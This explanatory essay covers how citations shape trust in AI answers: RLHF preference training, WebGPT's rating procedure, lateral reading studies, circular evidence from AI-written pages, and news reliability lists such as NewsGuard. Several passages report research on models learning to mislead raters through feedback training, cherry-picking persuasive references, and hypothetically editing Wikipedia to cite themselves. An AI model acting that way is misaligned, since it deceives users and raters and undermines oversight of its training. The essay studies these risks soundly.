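# Source credibility and circular evidence as the web fills with AI-generated text

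## How citations let people judge answers they cannot check

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies build chat assistants on these models, and many of the assistants search the web and cite pages in their answers. Readers can use these citations to check claims. Citations can also help during training, when developers pay people to judge answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. Someone who does not know the subject can still consult the pages an answer cites when judging it.

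When people use citations to judge an answer, a great deal depends on the cited pages. *Source credibility* means how far a source deserves belief on a given question. People had trouble judging it long before language models existed, and the models complicate the task because they now write part of the web that they search. A search may return a page written by a model, perhaps the same one that is composing the answer. If it is the same model, a person who accepts the answer because of that page is treating the model's earlier statement as evidence for its later one.

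### Training on preferences

Training from human feedback (often RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. It then runs as follows:

1. The model produces two answers to the same question.
2. A *rater*, a person whom the developer pays to judge answers, chooses the better one.
3. The developer collects thousands of such choices and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number.
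4. The developer optimises the first model so that its answers score higher.

The third step usually rests on a simple formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

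If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula contains no term for truth, so whatever raters reliably prefer gets high scores, whether or not it is true.

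Developers commonly use two methods for the fourth step. Reinforcement learning changes the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the parameters. Instead, the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that pairwise preferences are essential to both training and evaluation, and that the reason for a given preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it.

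### The rater who does not know the subject

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks raters to compare two chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 8 and defines the more helpful one as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". This is sensible for a recipe or a draft letter, since raters can judge what they would like to receive.

Suppose instead that the question is about licensing small nuclear reactors, and a rater from outside the field has to choose between a correct but dull answer and a wrong one that reads as if an engineer wrote it. She has to judge by what she can see, such as fluency, detail, length and a confident tone, and her choice is recorded in the same form as an expert's. The reward model then rewards those qualities, and optimisation produces more of them.

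Hiring experts is an obvious but partial remedy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses projects that treat raters' labels as evidence about an objective matter, and on that view developers should choose raters for their expertise. But experts are expensive, no team has them for every subject, and they do not always agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for experts who judged how well mental-health responses handled boundaries. (This statistic estimates the proportion of variation in ratings that is due to differences between the responses.) Mental health is a hard case, and experts would probably agree more on factual questions such as the date of a treaty.

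It is hard to say how much damage uninformed rating does. The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators a long passage, a question with two possible answers, a model's argument for one of them, and three minutes to reach a verdict. After the model was trained from feedback with a reward model built for the task, evaluators approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, though correctness barely changed. They accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training.

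In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found major bugs that they thought made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they could not find evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of its effect in ordinary training remains an open question. The bugs they describe are in the feedback training, so they cast more doubt on the rise to 65.1% than on the starting figure of 41.0%, which is already high given that people had the relevant text in front of them.

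Citations make judging an answer easier for raters who don't know the subject. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), an early benchmark for answers with sources, observes that it is extremely hard to judge whether any but the simplest claim is factual. With a source attached, a rater who knows nothing about reactors can at least read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the answer and whether the source seems trustworthy.

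### WebGPT

In 2021, OpenAI built WebGPT, an early system based on this idea. It was a version of the company's GPT-3 model that answered questions with the help of a search engine. The technology is long obsolete, but Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) published the rating procedure step by step in *WebGPT*, along with their doubts about it.

The browser was text-only. At each turn, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of past actions. It had to reply with one command from a fixed list: send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, go back, or quote. The quote command copied an extract from the page and stored it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing stopped when the model issued an end command or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the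 quotes. The model then used the question and the stored quotes to write an answer with numbered citations.

To teach GPT-3 the use of the browser, the team recorded about 6,200 demonstrations by people and trained the model to imitate them. It then collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The work fell to 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and the five busiest supplied about half of the data. A comparison took around ten minutes and had seven steps:

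1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should go unanswered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for the usefulness of what they contain, and for coherence.
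7. Weigh everything up and give a final comparison of overall usefulness.

Nakano and colleagues asked the contractors to judge whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. The contractors did not have to establish whether the answers were true. Nakano and colleagues told them they did not need to do independent research, because it would have been difficult and subjective. Unsupported information came first in the list of criteria for the final rating, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core of the question.

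When OpenAI announced the system, it justified this substitution by saying that checking a claim against a source is more manageable and less ambiguous than checking it against the world. Less ambiguity should make different raters agree more often. Pairs of contractors agreed 73% of the time, and a contractor and a researcher agreed 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time. Nakano and colleagues give no comparable figure for raters working without references, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

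The team trained the reward model only on the final comparison ratings, not on the trustworthiness ratings or claim-by-claim marks. They also merged "much better" with "better", so ten minutes of reading produced only a preference for A, a preference for B, or a tie. The team did try adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that required the reward model to predict some of the other annotations as well as the final choice, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This may be partly because there was too little data, since for most of the project contractors could skip everything except the final rating in nine out of ten comparisons.

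The reward model still received the references, each with its title, domain name and extract. It could learn to prefer good sources only from the pattern of final choices, which may reflect how credible a source looks as much as how credible it is.

The system did well by its designers' goals. The best version, which had 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Raters preferred the chosen answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Different raters, who saw the answers without the citations, preferred them to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

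WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. It answered 75% of them truthfully, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, GPT-3 declined to comment, while WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues present this answer as a failure and connect it with the model sometimes quoting highly unreliable sources. They guessed that the training questions had been too different from these. The rating instructions may also have a weakness here, because a claim could count as supported if it was common knowledge, and many people mistake common misconceptions for common knowledge.

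The larger concern in the WebGPT paper is about more capable systems, because its procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The paper reports early signs of this in WebGPT, which went along with the assumptions in a question. In a small test, the researchers phrased a question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. The affirming versions tended to draw more inaccurate answers, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. OpenAI's announcement concludes that citations will eventually not be enough for judging factual accuracy. Both texts suggest debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim, as a possible remedy.

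WebGPT's makers gave the model a fixed set of commands and required references. But *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) notes that in current services, the model itself often determines what to search for and where to place citations.

### Support, credibility and truth

In the WebGPT instructions, "supported" covers two judgements, one about a passage and one about its publisher. The exercise was meant to assess a third thing, whether the answer was true. Confusion about citations very often comes from mistaking one of these for another.

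*Citation support* is whether the cited passage supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard test. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the paragraph doesn't mention his age. The test does not assess the quality of the source. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and don't judge whether the statement is true in itself.

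Whether a source is credible depends on the question it is used to answer. A railway museum may be an excellent authority on locomotives and a poor one on vaccines. A rater can seldom judge credibility from the cited passage alone, because they need to know something about who published it and how the publisher came to know what it claims.

A claim can be false even if the cited passage supports it and the publisher is credible. If a reputable encyclopedia gets a date wrong, an answer that repeats the date and cites the entry will be wrong too. Similarly, a claim from an unreliable website can be true, such as the correct boiling point of water.

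In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 484 specialists from 32 fields write questions from their own work and then judge the answers of several AI systems. For each claim, the specialists rated separately whether it was correct, whether the cited source supported it, and whether that source was reliable. When GPT-4 had to cite pages from memory, without a search, it gave addresses at plausible institutions, such as nasa.gov for astronomy and nih.gov for medicine, but more than 60% of the time the content of the page was unrelated to the claim. A rater who looked only at the domain name would have missed this. In medicine, across all the systems, about 35% of claims lacked complete support, and about 51% cited sources that the specialists rated lower than "reliable" (the scale also offered "somewhat reliable"). Yet in many fields the specialists judged more than 85% of claims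 to be correct. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, but correctness, support and reliability still need to be rated separately.

A rater can judge whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two texts, but judging the source's credibility takes some knowledge of publishers, and judging the claim's truth may take education in the subject. The rate of citation support does not measure accuracy, though it is tempting to report it that way because support is the easiest of the three to check. The terms also vary between projects. In WebGPT, a "supported" claim needed backing from a reliable source or common knowledge, while an "attributable" statement, as Rashkin and colleagues define it, may rest on any source.

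### Circular evidence

A rater can try to assess both support and credibility by looking at the page. But a page can pass both tests and still be worthless as evidence because of how its text was produced.

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1913. A travel site publishes the answer in an article about the town. Some months later, another person asks when the bridge opened, and the system performs *retrieval*, which means it searches for documents and gives some of them to the model. One of them is the travel article, and the model again answers 1931, now with a citation.

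A rater who follows the WebGPT procedure will find that the article backs the claim and the site looks respectable, so she will mark the claim as supported. But the article would have given whatever year the model produced the first time, so it is evidence only of the model's earlier answer, not of any fact about the bridge.

*Circular evidence* is support for a claim that derives from the claim itself or from the system that made it. It can arise without anyone lying, even if the travel writer in the example rephrased every sentence by hand. The claim can also be true. If the model had given 1913, the article would have been correct but still circular, and seeing it would have given a reader no more reason to believe the date.

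Sources are *independent*, rather than circular, when their errors do not come from one another or from a common origin. The town's own record of the opening ceremony would be independent of the model, but two more travel sites that copied the article would not, however often a search showed them agreeing.

The page may show no sign of this. To discover it, the rater would have to find out where the travel writer got the date, and the WebGPT instructions did not require her to do that independent research. Nakano and colleagues raised only a more deliberate variant, in which a model with access to web forms edits Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer.

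## How human raters judge a cited source

A rater can judge an unfamiliar page among an answer's references by how it looks and reads, by what she already thinks of its publisher, or by leaving the page to find out what other people say about the publisher. The last method takes more time and skill. WebGPT's contractors did not have to do independent research, so they may well have relied on the quicker methods.

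People also rely on search rankings to judge sources. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes an earlier study in which researchers watched over a hundred college students search online. The higher Google ranked a site, the more reliable the students thought it was. A rater who reads a model's references doesn't see a ranking, although a ranking may have determined which pages the model could cite.

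### Fact checkers, historians and students

Most earlier research had looked at typical users. Wineburg and McGrew, of the Stanford History Education Group, wanted to know what skilled people do. They recruited 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and university or college posts, and 25 first-year Stanford students. Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample" (Spector, 2017, *Fact checkers outperform historians when evaluating online information*). Participants thought aloud while using live websites and could open any other page. The researchers recorded their screens and scored their conclusions.

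One task used two articles about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the other from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The College broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has a few hundred members. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group of pupils, and it had an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name.

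Participants had up to five minutes for each site. All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while five of the historians did not clearly choose either one and 60% of the students preferred the College. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the quality of their conclusions about the College, the fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references, and several said these made them trust the article more. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, but the others included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. Students liked the headings, the bullet points and the absence of advertisements. One student took the .org address as a sign that a government agency might have subsidised the site.

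The fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for the historians who left it at all. One fact checker stayed for only eight seconds before searching Google for the organisation's name. He read on Wikipedia that it was a socially conservative group and saw links to reports by a newspaper and civil rights organisations. When he returned to the article, he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and understood what it implied for gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

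Wineburg and McGrew use the term *lateral reading* for opening new browser tabs to learn about a site from other sites before giving it much attention. In vertical reading, the reader stays on the site and judges it by what is there.

Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site lists its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, but neither site mentions the firm. Participants had five minutes. Those who had not reached the institute's website by then were told that someone else was paying for the site and got up to three more minutes to find out who.

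| Group | Score before any hint (0 to 4) | Average time to find the institute | Share who found the firm | Their average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 3.3 | 51 s | 100% | 3 min 25 s |
| Historians | 1.3 | 3 min 40 s | 60% | 6 min |
| Students | 0.52 | 5 min 18 s | 40% | 6 min 59 s |

Leaving the site was not enough for one historian, who searched for its name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", which did not help, and went back to reading the site. The fact checkers searched more carefully. They also looked through the search results before opening any, which Spector reports as "click restraint". One skipped the first four results and chose a page on SourceWatch, a website about front groups and lobbying, then followed its citation to a radio report to confirm the page's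 claim.

The study is small, and its tasks suit fact checkers. On minimumwage.com, the top score went to people who identified the public relations firm, which nobody could do without leaving the site. Knowledge of the subject might have mattered more on a page with an honest publisher and a wrong number. Lateral reading also requires trusting other sources, such as the editors of Wikipedia or SourceWatch, and it works only if those editors know something they did not get from the original site.

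Lateral reading can be taught. Edutopia, an education website, describes a later test with 499 high school students, which again used minimumwage.com. Half of the students had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, and they improved more than those who had ordinary lessons. A company that employs raters for months could afford five hours of teaching, though a classroom test does not show whether people keep up the habit when they have hundreds of pages to read.

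### What Google asks of its raters

Many schools and libraries give people checklists for judging websites, and Wineburg complained to Spector that these "fit the web circa 2001". Google has a much longer set of instructions for the raters who judge its search results. In *Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, Shepard (2026), who secretly worked as a rater, says there are over 10,000 of them. They mainly assess search results rather than chatbot answers, but their job includes judging unfamiliar pages, and the standard they use is public.

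Under Google's *General Guidelines* (September 2025), raters give two main kinds of rating. "Needs Met" measures how well a result serves the person who searched. "Page Quality", on a scale from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Google tells raters that an encyclopedia page is not necessarily of higher quality than a humour page, so a high rating does not mean the rater found the page to be true.

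When rating page quality, raters consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google shortens to E-E-A-T. Experience is first-hand familiarity with a subject, expertise is knowledge or skill, authoritativeness is a reputation as a source people turn to, and trust is whether a page is honest, accurate and safe to rely on. How much each quality matters depends on the question. Someone who has had chemotherapy can describe what it feels like, but a reader who wants to know about doses needs an oncologist. The guidelines emphasize "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance, where bad information could do serious harm.

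Google expects its raters to do something close to lateral reading, and urges them to "become a website detective and explorer". They have to find out who is responsible for a site and who created its content. Google also tells them how to search for information about the site's reputation and what to do if they find none.

The Lowest rating covers harmful pages, harmfully misleading information, untrustworthy pages and spam. An earlier wording, which Search Engine Journal quotes, required it for any page designed to deceive people about its purpose or who was responsible for its content. The 2025 edition still lists both kinds of deception. Minimumwage.com would probably have qualified for the Lowest rating, but a rater would first have had to discover the public relations firm behind it, which four of the ten historians never did.

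Google's search quality rater guidelines describe generative AI as a helpful tool that people can also misuse. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Search Quality Rater Guidelines* explains that publishers may use AI tools if the content offers unique value. Main content made with little to no effort, originality or added value belongs in the Lowest category, and TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* points out that this includes AI-generated content with no added value. That category also includes "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages that do little for visitors.

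These rules are hard to apply to a single page. A rater can see whether an article is thin or repetitive, but she usually can't see how much work went into it, or whether the same publisher put out ten thousand similar articles that week. She can catch a copied article by searching for one of its sentences, but that search will find nothing if a model has reworded the article.

Ratings don't directly change where a page appears in Google's results. Google uses them to measure how well its search systems work and to provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving those systems. Google says raters often compare two sets of results side by side, which resembles the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that the September 2025 edition of the guidelines also added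 examples for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. The guidelines describe what raters should do but don't measure how often they succeed.

### The pull of citations

The historians who trusted the College because of its footnotes had not opened them. Much larger studies of AI search suggest that references have a similar effect on the general public.

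For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. They collected over 12,000 votes in seven weeks and analysed them with the same formula developers use for reward models, adding terms for features such as length and number of citations.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so if two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead on the normalised citation measure raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, which corresponds to a chance of about 58%.

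To find out whether the content of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

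That conclusion is a little too strong. The analysis is correlational, as acknowledged in the paper, and an answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, so voters may have liked the claims rather than the citations. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the model had inferred only slightly more than the page supported, which a reader could forgive. Models that reason before answering also cited fewer sources than comparable models without that step, yet generally did better, so people do not simply vote for the longest list of sources.

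Voters also favoured some kinds of source over others. After allowing for the number of citations, the analysis found small positive coefficients for technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057). Wikipedia's coefficient was negative (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles cited in losing answers were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events, so the negative coefficient need not mean that people distrust Wikipedia.

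A randomised experiment gives better evidence that references cause trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, and showed them results for nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews. Some participants learned that AI had produced it, while others saw the same text presented as a traditional search result. Among those who saw AI results, some got reference links, which could be valid, broken or invented, and others got none. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each response was.

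People trusted the same text less, on average, when they believed AI had produced it. Adding references raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer with a friend, and invalid references raised both as much as valid ones did. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. The increase in trust was significant for questions about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs that AI might replace, but not for the other six.

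Li and Aral also measured behaviour and found that people with more trust in the AI results clicked on them more but spent less time on them. References led people to click more and spend longer, so they encouraged some checking, but not enough to make the bad links less persuasive than the good ones. This was a laboratory experiment about public affairs, and people might be more careful when they are about to spend their own money.

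### How many people check

A bad citation can work as well as a good one if hardly anyone opens the links. In 2026, The Brussels Times reported on a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers, in which 26% of users said they clicked on the sources a chatbot gave them. The figure was 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. These figures are self-reported, and the association has an interest in the matter because its members lose visitors when people don't click.

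Of these users, 90% would believe the chatbot when they considered the cited source trustworthy, compared with 10% when they considered it untrustworthy and 25% when they had no strong view. A strong opinion of the source also led many of them to rely on the publisher's name instead of reading what it had written. 35% did so with highly trusted sources and 32% with highly distrusted ones.

The 25% is hard to reconcile with Li and Aral's experiment, where even invented references raised trust. Perhaps people are more sceptical of an unknown source when asked about it in a survey than when they see its link under a fluent answer.

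Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from real conversations in which a chatbot answered and the user wrote back. In about three quarters of them, the chatbot made a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, and the user's reply engaged with it. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The rest continued without a visible challenge.

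Phrases that invoke research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, while web addresses appeared in only 1.33%. The first figure may be too high, because a small check suggested that only about two thirds of the phrases really invoked an authority, which would lower the share to roughly 21%. The second may be too low, because the saved records had lost some sources. About 40% of the answers with citation-like wording from Perplexity, an AI search service, had no source left in the data, so users may have seen links that the researchers could not.

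Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' replies, and one person reviewed a sample of its decisions. The records do not include clicks, so a user who opened a source and was satisfied without saying so counts as having accepted the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it sends the question back to the model that made the claim. Scrutiny also varied so widely that the average describes few people well. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers.

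### From ordinary users to paid raters

None of these results comes from paid raters assessing the sources in a chatbot's answer. Search Arena's voters were volunteers who asked their own questions. Li and Aral's participants were members of the public, as were the people in the British survey and in the recorded conversations. The fact checkers in the Stanford study vet claims for a living, but for news organisations.

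Users' click rates are the least reliable guide to how raters behave, because a user can ignore the links, whereas WebGPT's contractors had to read the references. A developer who wants raters to open sources can make it part of the task and check whether they do.

The preference for answers with more references probably carries over to some extent to raters paid by the task, since it appeared in historians with doctorates, volunteers from 136 countries and a representative American sample. The historians are the most worrying case, because their professional experience evaluating sources did not protect them on the web. Good instructions might weaken the effect in paid raters, but these studies don't show how much would remain.

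Search Arena's voters also had an advantage over paid raters, because they had written the questions and knew what they wanted from the answer. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the same comparisons, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is about taste rather than accuracy, but paid raters, like the experts, judge answers to questions they didn't write.

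The difference between users and raters may matter less for training than it seems. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could use the user votes they collected to train reward models. A developer who did so would train a model on the choices of people who may never have opened a link.

### Time limits, excerpts and machine-written prose

Raters who are short of time skip lateral reading first. The fact checkers took almost three and a half minutes on average to trace minimumwage.com to its public relations firm, and the historians who managed it took six. A rater with ten minutes for two answers cannot do that for every reference. She can still look at the page and recognise a name in a few seconds, so appearance and familiarity will influence her rating more. Practice helps, since the fact checkers found the institute behind the site in under a minute, and published lists of reliable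 sources may save a search. Some raters may ask an AI tool instead, which is quick, but they then have to decide whether to believe it.

Developers may show raters an excerpt instead of the whole page. This keeps the logo and layout from impressing them, but it also hides the author's name, the "About" page, and any later paragraph that takes back what the excerpt says. Raters then have to rely much more on the domain name, and a name like minimumwage.com doesn't help someone who has never heard of it. Excerpts interfere less with lateral reading, provided that raters know the publisher's name and are allowed to search for it. One of the fact checkers looked at the minimumwage.com article for six seconds before going elsewhere.

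Machine-written prose does the most damage to judgements based on appearance. The students trusted the College's article for its clear headings, scientific language and references, all of which a language model can add to any text in seconds, accurate or not. A familiar publisher's name is still useful if its editors check what they print, but a reader can't tell from the page whether they did. Lateral reading is still a good way to find out who runs a site, but it is less reliable for checking a particular claim because the other pages a rater opens may all be a model's rewordings of the same article.

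## Sources whose reliability is disputed

Raters who have no time to investigate a publisher can look it up on a reliability list. A developer can also build such a list into a search or training system, so that the lookup is automatic. Either way, the judgement moves from the rater to whoever made the list.

### How the lists are made

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists who score news outlets from 0 to 100. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), it uses nine disclosed criteria and sells its assessments to advertisers, consumers and AI developers. Each criterion carries a fixed number of points. Avoiding the repeated publication of false or seriously misleading content earns 22, gathering and presenting information responsibly earns 18, and disclosing ownership and financing earns 7.5. An outlet that met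 every criterion except disclosure of ownership and financing could therefore score 92.5.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt started in 2015, rates outlets separately for political leaning and factual reporting, and adds an overall credibility grade. Wikipedia's list of "perennial sources" began as a way to stop editors from repeating the same arguments. It summarises what volunteer editors concluded in past discussions of whether articles may cite an outlet, with verdicts such as "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". Editors sometimes rate parts of an outlet separately. For example, they treat articles by Forbes staff as generally reliable and those by its outside contributors as generally unreliable.

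These lists measure slightly different things. NewsGuard's score combines accuracy with openness about the publisher, while Wikipedia's editors judge only whether an encyclopedia can cite a source.

### How closely they agree

*High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. It combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 web domains, estimating values where a set did not cover a domain.

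A high correlation means that the lists rank outlets in a similar order. They may still set different cutoffs for what is acceptable, which matters to a developer who wants to exclude everything below the cutoff. For example, Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard* (2025) reports that NewsGuard gave Consortium News, a left-wing American site, 47.5 out of 100 and advised readers to proceed with caution. Media Bias/Fact Check called the site "mostly factual" with medium credibility, and a third company, Ad Fontes Media, found it unreliable. Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence if their compilers read the same fact-checks, because their errors are then not independent.

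Ordinary people, as a group, are good at judging which news sources are reliable. *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two experiments in which nearly 2,000 Americans in total rated how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The sources were mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds. With the two parties weighted equally, participants' trust ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact checkers.

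That number is high partly because of which sources were chosen. A panel that can tell a national newspaper from a hoax site will produce a high correlation even if it cannot rank two national newspapers, and developers are more likely to need help with the newspapers. The panel also did much worse when the researchers left out ratings from people who did not know the source. Unfamiliarity was a useful warning because most of the bad sites were obscure. But a small-town newspaper is obscure too, and a national panel would probably rate it lower for that reason.

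### Objections to the lists

Conservative outlets say the lists favour the left. Newsmax's *Megamergers Omnicom, IPG Mum About NewsGuard Bias* (2025) cites three annual studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which found that NewsGuard gave liberal outlets significantly higher ratings than conservative ones. Newsmax also objects to the Washington Post's perfect score, citing what it considers faulty reporting on the origins of COVID-19 and on Hunter Biden's laptop. Newsmax is a party to this dispute, because NewsGuard rates it poorly. NewsGuard replies that its low-rated critics come from both sides, and points out that Consortium News sued it for defamation and lost.

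A gap between the average scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets can't establish whether NewsGuard's journalists are biased, because it would also appear if they were fair and the conservative outlets in the sample made more errors. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to check a random sample of articles from each outlet without knowing which outlet published them. Pennycook and Rand's balanced panel is some evidence against the idea that expert rankings merely reflect partisanship, but only for large differences between sources.

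Consortium News raised another objection in its lawsuit, unrelated to political leaning. It said that NewsGuard had objected to five commentaries and then put a warning on more than 20,000 articles and videos. A single score treats a publisher's best and worst work alike. But readers need some idea of a publisher's reliability before they read all its work, and repeated errors in five articles are some evidence of how well it edits. Wikipedia's practice of rating parts of an outlet separately, by author or subject, is a reasonable compromise, but it requires many more judgements.

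The lists also cover English-language news much better than news in most other languages. NewsGuard has added outlets in countries such as France, Germany and Italy, which improves coverage in those languages but not in Hindi or Swahili. If a developer treats unrated pages as unreliable, a model answering a question about Kenya will learn to favor a rated British newspaper over an unrated Kenyan one.

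NewsGuard also has a financial interest in people worrying about bad sources, because it sells ratings. It responds that its criteria are public, so anyone can apply them and compare the results. This defence is stronger for its scores than for its alarming reports about chatbots, because NewsGuard also chooses the questions used in those reports.

### The US government's dispute with NewsGuard

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, demanded NewsGuard's records going back to its founding. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that the largest advertising agencies had colluded since 2018 on a common standard for which websites to avoid, and that NewsGuard and similar firms had used the label "misinformation" to promote defunding disfavoured political views. Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled and accepted ten-year orders, according to Legal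 Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*. An order on the merger of two other agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, has similar terms.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. According to the timeline in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard says the FTC's demand for its records was retaliation for its journalism, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the merger order effectively stopped Omnicom from using its services. The FTC dropped the demand in April, saying that the settlement had made it unnecessary. The settlement bars the agencies from directing clients' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard responded that this made the harm worse.

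*FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC denies retaliating and describes its inquiry as an antitrust investigation. A federal judge refused NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, which left the question of retaliation open. NewsGuard appealed, and at the hearing on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

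The orders bind advertising agencies, and AI developers can still buy NewsGuard's ratings. But developers now have a reason to avoid or prefer NewsGuard that is unrelated to the accuracy of its scores.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

American political groups run websites that resemble local newspapers. These sites are hard to classify on any list of source reliability because much of what they publish may be true, but they mislead readers about who is publishing it and why.

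Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard's analysts tested how seven chatbots handled partisan news sites, using election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. They published the results in Politico on 25 September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

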